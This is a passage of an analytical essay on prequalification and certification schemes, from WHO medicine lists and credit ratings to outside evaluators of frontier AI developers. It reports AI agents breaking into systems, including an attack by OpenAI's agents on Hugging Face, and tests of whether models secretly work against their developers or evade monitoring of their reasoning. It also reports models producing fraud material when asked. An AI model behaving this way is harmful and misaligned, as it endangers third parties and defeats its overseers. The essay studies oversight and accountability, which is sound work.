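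WHO's assessors review the technical file on each medicine and inspect the factory and the contractors that ran the studies. After approval, they review changes to the product, reinspect the factory, periodically requalify the medicine and survey its quality in the field. Manufacturers accept this scrutiny because prequalification brings them customers. Large purchasers such as the Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, require it for bulk purchases, as *A qualitative assessment of the challenges of WHO prequalification for anti-malarial drugs* explains.

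The medicines on the list do seem to be much better. In 2008, survey teams collected 935 samples of antimalarials from public stores, pharmacies and informal markets in six African countries. *Survey of the quality of selected antimalarial medicines circulating in six countries* (Sabartova, Toumi and Ondari, 2011) reports that laboratories fully tested 267 of them and 28.5% failed. According to WHO's *Report on the meeting on the survey of the quality of antimalarials*, 3 of the 83 prequalified samples failed (4%), compared with 73 of the 184 others (40%).

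The samples were not fully representative, and part of the gap could reflect where they came from. In Tanzania, for example, 95% of imported antimalarials were prequalified, but the national regulator also seemed to have quality reasonably under control. A later survey within Tanzania avoids some of this problem, with 1,737 samples from a nationally representative set of private shops. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* (Bassat, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) reports that the odds that an artemisinin-based medicine was of poor quality were 90% lower if it was prequalified.

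These comparisons do not measure how much WHO improved the medicines, because good manufacturers may have been more likely to apply. Buyers may not care about the difference, since a list that only identifies good manufacturers is still useful, but it matters to a government that hopes prequalification will make products safer. An external assessment published by WHO (2019) found some improvement. Changes that manufacturers made to win approval also benefited other medicines made on the same production lines.

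The surveys also show why WHO approves a particular medicine from a particular factory rather than approving a whole company. One well-known global brand of antimalarial often failed when it came from Nigeria but not when it came from elsewhere.

### What the medicines scheme cost

In the 2008 survey, 111 of the 184 samples without prequalification passed their tests. Buyers who chose only prequalified medicines therefore missed many good ones, although some of the manufacturers may never have applied for prequalification. By 2010, WHO had not prequalified an antimalarial from any manufacturer in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa.

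Approval is also slow. *Navigating complexity to improve global access*, a report by the Global Health Technologies Coalition and Duke University, examined how long more than two dozen health products took to win approval. The average was 17 months, according to the news site Health Policy Watch. WHO has disputed some of the report's claims, and the researchers have stood by them, the news outlet Devex reported. Manufacturers may cause much of the delay. For a full assessment of a vaccine, WHO's *Report on the performance of PQT on key performance indicators* (2024) sets a target of 720 days, including 450 for the manufacturer's work. Either way, a developer might replace an AI model several times in 17 months.

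After WHO approved a medicine, national regulators could take up to two more years to register it. WHO set up a procedure for sharing its assessments with them, and by 2017 registration under that procedure took 93 days on average. Governments that prequalify AI could also save time by accepting one another's checks, but they would then accept any mistakes in those checks too.

Prequalification seems to have increased competition in medicines, although we might expect such a demanding scheme to protect the companies already on the list. The number of manufacturers with at least one prequalified medicine rose from 9 in 2003 to 72 in 2018, and more than 40% of the 72 were from developing countries. Before they had WHO's approval, these companies struggled to convince international buyers that their cheaper products were good. The external assessment estimates that each dollar spent on running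 the programme contributed to savings of $30 to $40, mostly because new competitors brought prices down. Other organisations contributed to these savings, and some prices might have fallen anyway, so the estimate probably overstates WHO's effect.

Small buyers gained less from prequalification. Nebot Giralt and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 15 small and medium-sized organisations that buy medicines for poorer countries. Some said that prequalified medicines cost more or were hard to find, and that suppliers had little interest in small orders. The organisations usually bought a wide range of medicines from wholesalers, so a list of individual products from individual factories was little help. Several wanted someone to prequalify the distributors as well. A school that buys an AI tutor from a reseller would have much the same problem, because it may not know which model the tutor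 runs on.

Most medicines were also outside the scheme. *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* reports that 86% of the drugs WHO had prequalified by June 2009 were for HIV. *Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics and Medicines against Noncommunicable Diseases in Western Cameroon* describes a survey of 506 samples of 13 other types of medicine in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo. WHO's programme included three of these types, and only one sample was a prequalified product.

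The scheme has worked best where a few large purchasers bought only from its list and laboratories could measure quality. Governments could give an AI gatekeeper similar purchasing power by buying together, but it could not yet rely on laboratories to measure quality.

### How US cities have bought AI

Many public bodies that buy AI need the kind of help WHO gives to aid agencies. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The cities were just starting to write rules for AI, so their practices have probably changed since. The sample leaned towards large cities, and smaller ones may have had even less expertise.

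Some city employees did not know what to ask an AI vendor. Others asked for measures of accuracy but could not tell whether the answers were good. Vendors often refused to provide basic information, such as how accuracy varied between demographic groups, calling it proprietary. One IT director turned down a vendor for refusing, because her city's policy required an AI review before any purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

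A shared gatekeeper could reduce the cost of reviews and give buyers more bargaining power. If 50 cities each spend $20,000 to examine the same chatbot, they spend $1 million in total on 50 shallow reviews. A single gatekeeper could spend $200,000 on one review, ten times the budget of any city. A vendor that can ignore one city's questions may answer them if it would otherwise lose 50 customers. Several of the employees wanted a third party to vet systems for them.

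But a list only works if purchases go through it, and these cities got most of their AI without a formal tender. Employees used free tools, bought cheap subscriptions with a city purchasing card, accepted donated software or joined contracts that another government had signed. Vendors also added AI features to software that a city was using. Many cities exempt small purchases from review because they assume that cheap products carry little risk. That assumption is reasonable for office supplies, but even free AI tools can be risky. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its vendor.

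A city can close this gap by sending every acquisition through a central review, even when the product is free. One of the cities did this, and another ran its AI reviews through a purchasing system its staff already used. The extra work may tempt employees to use unapproved tools quietly, so the gatekeeper could lose influence if approval is slow.

Purchasing rules can also change when a new government takes office. During the interview period, the Biden administration issued requirements for federal agencies' use of AI, which the Trump administration later revoked. Developers have less reason to invest in meeting criteria that may not last.

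### A cheap test for Nigerian finance

In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered financial institutions to install automated anti-money-laundering systems, including fraud detection tools. Banks have 18 months to comply. The order requires yearly audits once a system is running but specifies no test before purchase. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho built a test to show what buyers might miss (*Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, 2026).

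They wrote 150 messages in the style of Nigerian bank alerts and common scams, and asked six AI models to label each one as safe, suspicious or a scam. They also gave each model 160 requests for material a fraudster could use, some of them presented as fiction, education or internal testing. Each model did both tasks with no standing instructions, with a general instruction to behave safely, and with a detailed instruction that named Nigerian institutions and explained how to classify messages.

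The table shows, to the nearest percent, how often the models produced usable fraud material.

| Model | No instruction | General safety instruction | Nigerian instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 19% | 9% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 55% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 4% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 86% | 58% |
| Mistral Small | 99% | 3% | 1% |

A short instruction made Mistral Small far safer, which a gatekeeper would miss if it approved or rejected the model by name. The gatekeeper would have to approve the model together with its instructions, and buyers would have to leave those instructions in place.

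A model that handled these requests well could still misjudge messages. With the general safety instruction, GPT-4o mini refused almost all of the fraud requests but wrongly flagged 39% of the legitimate messages. Mistral Small wrongly flagged 45%. A bank that used either model to screen messages could tell many customers that its own alerts were scams. Under the Nigerian instruction, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly flagged only 6% of legitimate messages but missed about a quarter of the scams, so it would have passed a criterion that covered only false alarms.

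Uduimoh and colleagues argue that four widely used safety benchmarks could not have revealed these problems. Only one covers fraud, and none asks a model to recognise a genuine Nigerian bank message. They based this on what the benchmarks contain and did not compare the models' scores on them, but a test without any bank messages probably could not show whether a model recognises one. A national or global list would have the same weakness if its gatekeeper relied on general tests.

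The whole evaluation cost less than $2.50 in model usage fees, but that excludes most of the work. The researchers had to write the messages, ask a local expert to review the labels, and have one person score 2,880 responses to the fraud requests, which would take 48 hours at a minute each. The labelled messages are now public, so other buyers can reuse them, but developers can also train their models to pass the test.

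The results are rough. Only 66 of the messages were legitimate, so a model that wrongly flagged 6% of them could have an actual false-positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 15%. The messages were imitations, all in English, and most of the six models were small or old. We can't infer from the test how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

A small test can find common failures but not rare ones. If a model wrongly flags 40% of legitimate messages, testing it on ten legitimate messages will reveal the problem more than 99% of the time. A test of a few hundred messages would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. Buyers can therefore do some of the local testing themselves and leave the search for rare and severe failures to a gatekeeper with more money and better access to the model.

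### Whom the list protects

A gatekeeper's power comes from the purchases it controls. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion and purchasing standards that influence how suppliers design their products. A city has much less influence over a developer with hundreds of millions of users, and a developer that fails the city's check can still sell to everyone else.

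Other buyers may benefit anyway if the developer improves the model that all its customers use, much as manufacturers improved production lines that they used for several medicines. But a developer can limit the improvement to the customers who demanded it. In the Nigerian test, a single instruction accounted for most of the improvement in several models, and a developer could easily supply that instruction only to approved buyers.

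Moreira Tomei and colleagues also warn that the cost of complying with purchasing standards can keep companies out of the market. A $1 million application would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $1 billion in sales, but half of revenue for a start-up with $2 million. Criteria that demand a long record of safe use would exclude new companies even if applying were free. The medicines scheme shows that a list can also help newcomers if they can afford to apply and the gatekeeper judges the product rather than the company's fame.

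Prequalification can protect people who do not buy the product, if the gatekeeper chooses to consider harm to them. WHO's checks protect such people partly by accident. Bassat and colleagues explain that malaria medicines with too little active ingredient may help drug-resistant parasites spread, which endangers people who never took the medicine. A laboratory test that checks whether the tablet contains the right dose therefore protects them as well as the patient.

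With AI, protecting third parties often requires a separate test. The US cities with established privacy programmes or surveillance laws examined more closely how AI might affect residents, while employees in the other cities spoke more favourably of AI for policing. In the Nigerian evaluation, false alarms would mainly hurt the bank and its customers, but the fraud scripts could hurt anyone with a phone. A gatekeeper that answered only to the banks might set a strict limit on false alarms and not test for fraud scripts.

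## When can a buyer trust a safety certificate?

Suppliers usually choose and pay their certifier and show the certificate to potential buyers, whereas a gatekeeper that prequalifies suppliers works for the buyers. Certification is easier to set up because nobody has to organise the buyers first, but the certifier has a reason to please the company it is judging.

### Why unsafe suppliers want certificates most

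In the made-up lemons market, safe systems were worth 100 to a buyer and cost 80, while unsafe ones were worth 40 and cost 30. Safe suppliers left because buyers would pay only 70 for a system picked at random. Suppose a certifier can tell safe systems from unsafe ones and certifies only the safe ones. Buyers will then pay up to 100 for a certified system and 40 for any other. If sellers can charge those prices, a safe supplier earns 20 before paying for its certificate, so it returns to the market.

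An unsafe supplier would gain far more from a certificate than a safe one would. The unsafe supplier earns 10 without a certificate and would earn 70 with one, so it would pay up to 60, while a safe supplier would pay at most 20. A high price for certificates therefore drives away safe suppliers first, so buyers have to rely on the quality of the check.

The fee can still help if suppliers pay it whether or not they pass. If the fee is 15 per system and an unsafe supplier gains 60 by passing, it applies only if its chance of passing is more than 25%. If the check fails more than three quarters of unsafe applicants, no unsafe supplier will apply, and the certificate becomes more reliable than the check behind it. If suppliers pay only when they pass, an unsafe supplier loses nothing by applying.

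Certificates can also make a market worse. When 80% of systems are safe, buyers pay 88 for a system picked blindly, and safe suppliers stay without any certificate. If a certifier then offers to identify safe systems for 10 each, a safe supplier that accepts sells at 100 and keeps 90, slightly more than 88. But each safe supplier that gets certified lowers the average quality of the uncertified systems, and once more than half have done so, buyers will pay less than 80 for an uncertified system. The remaining safe suppliers then need certificates too. The same systems reach the same buyers as before, at an extra cost of 10 for each safe one. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can lower welfare by collapsing the uncertified market, even before counting the cost of the certificates.

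### What a certifier chooses to reveal

An honest certifier can still give buyers very little information. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that can discover a seller's quality exactly. The certifier publicly commits to a fee and a rule for what it will disclose. Sellers, who know their own quality and cannot change it, then decide whether to pay the fee. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. In a class of such markets, the certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

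A certifier can earn more by revealing nothing about the quality of systems than by publishing their exact values. In the disclosure example, five developers have systems worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every developer that pays. If buyers assume that any developer without one has the worst system, an uncertified system sells for 20 and a certified one for the average, 60. Each developer will therefore pay up to 40, and the certifier collects 200. If it published exact values instead, it could collect at most 90 with a single fee, by charging the developers of the three best systems 30 each.

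Suppose there is also a sixth developer, whose system does 40 of damage to whoever uses it. Buyers would pay nothing for an uncertified system, since they would suspect it was the harmful one. If the certifier approved all six, the average certified system would be worth about 43 and the certifier would collect 260. If it rejected the sixth, the average would stay at 60 and it would collect 300. It therefore sets a standard just high enough to exclude the harmful system, and buyers still cannot tell the system worth 100 from the one worth 20.

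The result depends on buyers distrusting developers that refuse to pay for certification. If the first five developers all refused, buyers would have no particular reason to think badly of any of them. The result also depends on there being only one certifier. Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, since a certifier can attract the best sellers by distinguishing them from the rest. But the certifiers in his model never issue false reports, and real certifiers might compete by issuing them.

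Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, find that when sellers can choose the quality of their goods, a certifier leads them to offer better goods, though not as good as they would offer if buyers were fully informed.

A certifier that reports only pass or fail isn't necessarily exploiting buyers. *Coarse Grades* points out that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products, typically keeps exact results confidential. Even a certifier that cares only about informing the public may prefer to report just a pass, because companies with middling results might refuse to take part if it published their scores. A buyer who sees only a pass still needs to find out how demanding the standard was.

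### When the seller picks the judge

A certificate can mislead buyers when the certifier checks too little. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) compared TRUSTe's clients with other sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested hundreds of thousands of sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. It found that 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so seeing the seal should have made visitors more worried.

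Edelman attributes this pattern to adverse selection. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe's requirements did not keep them out. The pattern did not appear among sites with the rival BBBOnline seal, which was harder to get. The comparison is slightly unfair to TRUSTe, because its seal concerned privacy practices and SiteAdvisor tested for other kinds of abuse, but visitors probably did not make that distinction. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

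Credit ratings failed at far greater cost. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how likely the securities were to default. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

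Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, blames the bad ratings on competition for clients. If one agency refused a triple-A rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant rival. John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found that a leading agency often gave higher ratings than its own model supported. They studied collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from slices of other debts. Before April 2007, 91% of those with a triple-A rating met only the agency's standard for the next grade down. Some of the bad ratings could still have been honest mistakes, since many people failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices.

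According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal scholars usually assert that the need to protect a reputation keeps certifiers reliable. Rating agencies had famous names to protect, but Scholl replies that the penalties for bad ratings were a decade away and too small to threaten them. Suppose a certifier earns $1 million by passing an unsafe product and loses $20 million in business if the truth comes out. If exposure would be immediate, cheating pays only when the chance of exposure is below 5%. If exposure would take ten years, the loss is worth $7.7 million today at 10% interest, and cheating pays when the chance is below about 13%. Safety failures in AI may take less time to appear, but rare ones would still be unlikely to expose a careless certifier.

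### Assigning and checking the auditors

A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. The state required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution and reported it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) covers 473 plants over two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

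Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (mostly soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The same auditors reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

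The experiment introduced the reforms together, so it cannot separate their individual effects. But it shows that auditors who know how to measure something may still misreport it when the client chooses and pays them.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a less certain success. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grade cards to display in their windows. County inspectors set the grades, so restaurants could not choose a more lenient grader. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared restaurants before and after the change, and cities that required the cards with cities that did not yet require them. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to them. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by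 20%.

That last finding has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the data and found no convincing evidence that the grades reduced illness. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began, and the fall in illness when it ended made the grades look effective. Without the illness data, it is harder to know whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more generous. The Gujarat study avoids this problem because its engineers measured the pollution themselves.

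The more reliable schemes gave the certifier little to gain from a favourable result. County inspectors kept their jobs whatever grade they gave, and auditors in the reformed part of Gujarat received the same fee whatever they found. By contrast, TRUSTe and the rating agencies could lose a paying client by being strict. Engineers in Gujarat could also catch a dishonest auditor within months, whereas the market took years to catch the rating agencies.

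Somebody also has to act on the results. In Los Angeles, customers did so to protect themselves. In Gujarat, factory smoke mostly harmed the neighbours, so the factories' customers had much less reason to care, and the audits needed a regulator with the power to punish polluters. A certificate about an AI system's danger to people other than its buyers would need similar backing.

Copying Gujarat's system for AI would be difficult. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions directly, but a second evaluator of an AI model might use the same imperfect tests as the first and make the same mistake. Scholl also warns that assigning auditors at random would remove their incentive to compete by inventing better methods. That loss would matter in a field where the methods are still poor, although auditors may compete on leniency instead, as the rating agencies did.

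### What a certificate for AI covers

An honest certifier can still mislead a buyer who misunderstands what the certifier checked. The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. Auditors check whether an organisation has a system for managing AI, including policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate for any model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had earned this certificate. A customer could infer from it that Anthropic had a process for dealing with risks, but not how often Claude makes dangerous mistakes.

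In October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) added three assessments to its existing ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them. One tests finished applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind most chatbots. The table compares all four.

| Assessment | What BSI examines | What a buyer can infer | What the buyer still doesn't know |
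|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | The organisation has a working process for handling risks | How safe any one product is |
| AI risk management | How a developer controls the risks of a particular product | Someone has looked for this product's risks and planned for them | Whether the controls would stop a rare or unforeseen failure |
| LLM performance | A finished application's correctness, consistency and toxicity, among other things | How well the application did on the tasks tested | How it behaves on other tasks, under attack or after an update |
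| High-risk biometric AI | Documents, quality management and, where relevant, models and data | The supplier has prepared for the European Union's legal assessment | Whether it would pass, as BSI cannot yet give the formal certification |

The performance test is probably the most useful of these to an ordinary business. It covers the application together with the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards, as the Nigerian fraud experiment suggests a check should. If a bank's chatbot gets 30 of 1,000 test questions wrong, its true error rate on similar questions is probably between 2% and 4%. The bank learns much less about whether someone could trick the chatbot into revealing customer data, unless the test includes such attacks.

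BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. BSI sells validation, so it has an interest in this finding. The figure also does not show whether those leaders would know which kind of validation they were getting. Suppliers that pass the risk management assessment receive a "Mark of Trust", which a hurried buyer may take as proof that the product is safe.

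A process certificate can show that a developer follows its own safety policy, but this is not very reassuring if the policy is vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, most of them drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, and a company might do more than it promises, but an outside auditor would struggle to prove that it had broken a commitment to do something "as appropriate".

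Evaluating a frontier model is a separate task from all of these, in which the evaluator asks what the model could do in the wrong hands or without supervision, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it. This information matters most for severe harm, including harm to people who bought nothing. The work is hard to standardise, and much of the evidence is held by the developer, so evaluators depend heavily on its cooperation.

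### Who evaluates the frontier developers?

After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, leading developers promised to let in more outsiders. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that evaluators at his company would also get "employee-like access".

Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the clause reproduced in The Western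 Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord's audit clause requires roughly what a management-system auditor checks, so a company could satisfy it with controls that work as intended but are too weak. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The clause also lets each company choose its own auditor and decide how much that auditor may see. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which might fill some of these gaps.

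Payment is the most obvious threat to evaluators' independence, since they often sign contracts with the developers they evaluate. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Evaluators who take no fee can still depend on the developers they test. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, said in 2025 that it had not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although they had given it free access and computing credits. It could not do much of its work if a developer denied it access. Other interests can matter too, such as a possible acquisition. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of OpenAI's evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by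 the newsletter writer thezvi, cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would copy one of the reforms in Gujarat, but developers would still decide which evaluators to admit unless someone else made the appointments. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking developers to admit several groups, give them the same access as the developers' own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control.

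Developers have so far granted outside evaluators very different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, in the lowest. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce as its first four embedded assessors. The table shows the terms of four of these arrangements, based on Reuters, thezvi and the evaluators' announcements.

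| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
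| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to a real audit. Six METR employees have company computers and office space, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to invite it back, but METR can tell the public when it thinks Anthropic is hiding something important. Reuters had reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. One person familiar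 with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than the access Altman promised. METR's first assignment there is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had asked to study much more. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Thezvi welcomes the work and thinks the evaluators are good choices, but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

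OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to the sensitive models and tools that matter most for the claims they check. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, because an evaluator with a narrow question and good access to the relevant evidence may learn more than one who can look at everything for a week. But buyers should treat each report as an answer only to its narrow question, not as general approval of OpenAI's safety.

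Limited access can still produce important findings. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the researchers had only six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was sometimes wrong or overconfident. Even so, the investigation showed the public how large the attack was. A short visit is more useful for documenting a known incident than for showing that nothing else went wrong.

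*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but customers may sign contracts in the meantime without knowing about the problem.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an evaluator needs to know is in the heads of the people who built the system. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

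The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said the company told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

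OpenAI denies that it fired the three safety researchers to punish them for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

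OpenAI did not say publicly what the further breach was, citing the privacy of employment matters, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right. An employer can have good reasons to dismiss someone for mishandling information and not to discuss it, but an employer that had acted on a pretext could also use privacy as a reason to say nothing.

Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators. The three had urged OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, in a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. It went ahead with outside assessments the following month, including one by METR, although Korbak had feared that it would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from them.

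The terms of those assessments restrict conversations with staff. Apollo's researchers can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

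OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps when an evaluator already knows whom to ask for, but an employee outside the approved group cannot confidentially tell Apollo about a problem. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would give such an employee a safer way to speak.

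## Should government license private safety verifiers?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own outside evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators could see and publish. A government could limit that choice by licensing private verifiers and excluding those that do careless work. This helps only if the government can tell a careful verifier from a careless one, which may be almost as hard as telling a safe AI system from an unsafe one.

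### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set out the most ambitious version of this idea, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) updated it. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper appeared and later co-founded Anthropic, so he has worked for two companies that the scheme would regulate.

The proposal responds to two weaknesses in existing regulation. Governments cannot write detailed technical rules as fast as AI changes. Industry standards bodies have more of the necessary expertise, but voters cannot hold them to account. This lack of accountability hardly mattered for steam boiler standards, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions, but it matters more for statistical measures of bias, because people disagree about what counts as fair treatment.

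In a regulatory market, the government decides what regulation must achieve and private companies work out how. The government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a broader principle such as public confidence in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the goal. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of them, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes requirements, checks that its clients follow them and, with the government's authority, can fine those that don't. The government keeps measuring the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

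Hadfield and Clark use the example of the risk that someone might make a biological weapon with a frontier model. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needs a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose testing justifies high confidence that even the strongest known attacks cannot get dangerous help from a model. At first, the panel would have to judge for itself what "high confidence" means. It would add more specific requirements or measurements as it learned from inspecting the companies' work.

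Supporters of private verifiers doubt that government would invent the tools needed to check AI safety, even if it could hire the engineers. A private verifier that found a better or cheaper test could win clients and attract investors. If it held licences in several countries, a developer could enter all of those markets through one verifier, although each country might still set its own targets.

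Another argument is that a government can supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. This is much less persuasive for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop. If there are six developers and three verifiers, the government must still supervise three organisations and have enough expertise to understand what they are doing. The case for private verifiers of frontier AI therefore depends mostly on whether they would be better than government at inventing tests.

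Buyers would not need to know anything about safety under this scheme. It would also protect strangers if the government included harm to them in its goals. But the government would have to know whether each verifier was achieving those goals.

### Legal protection in exchange for certification

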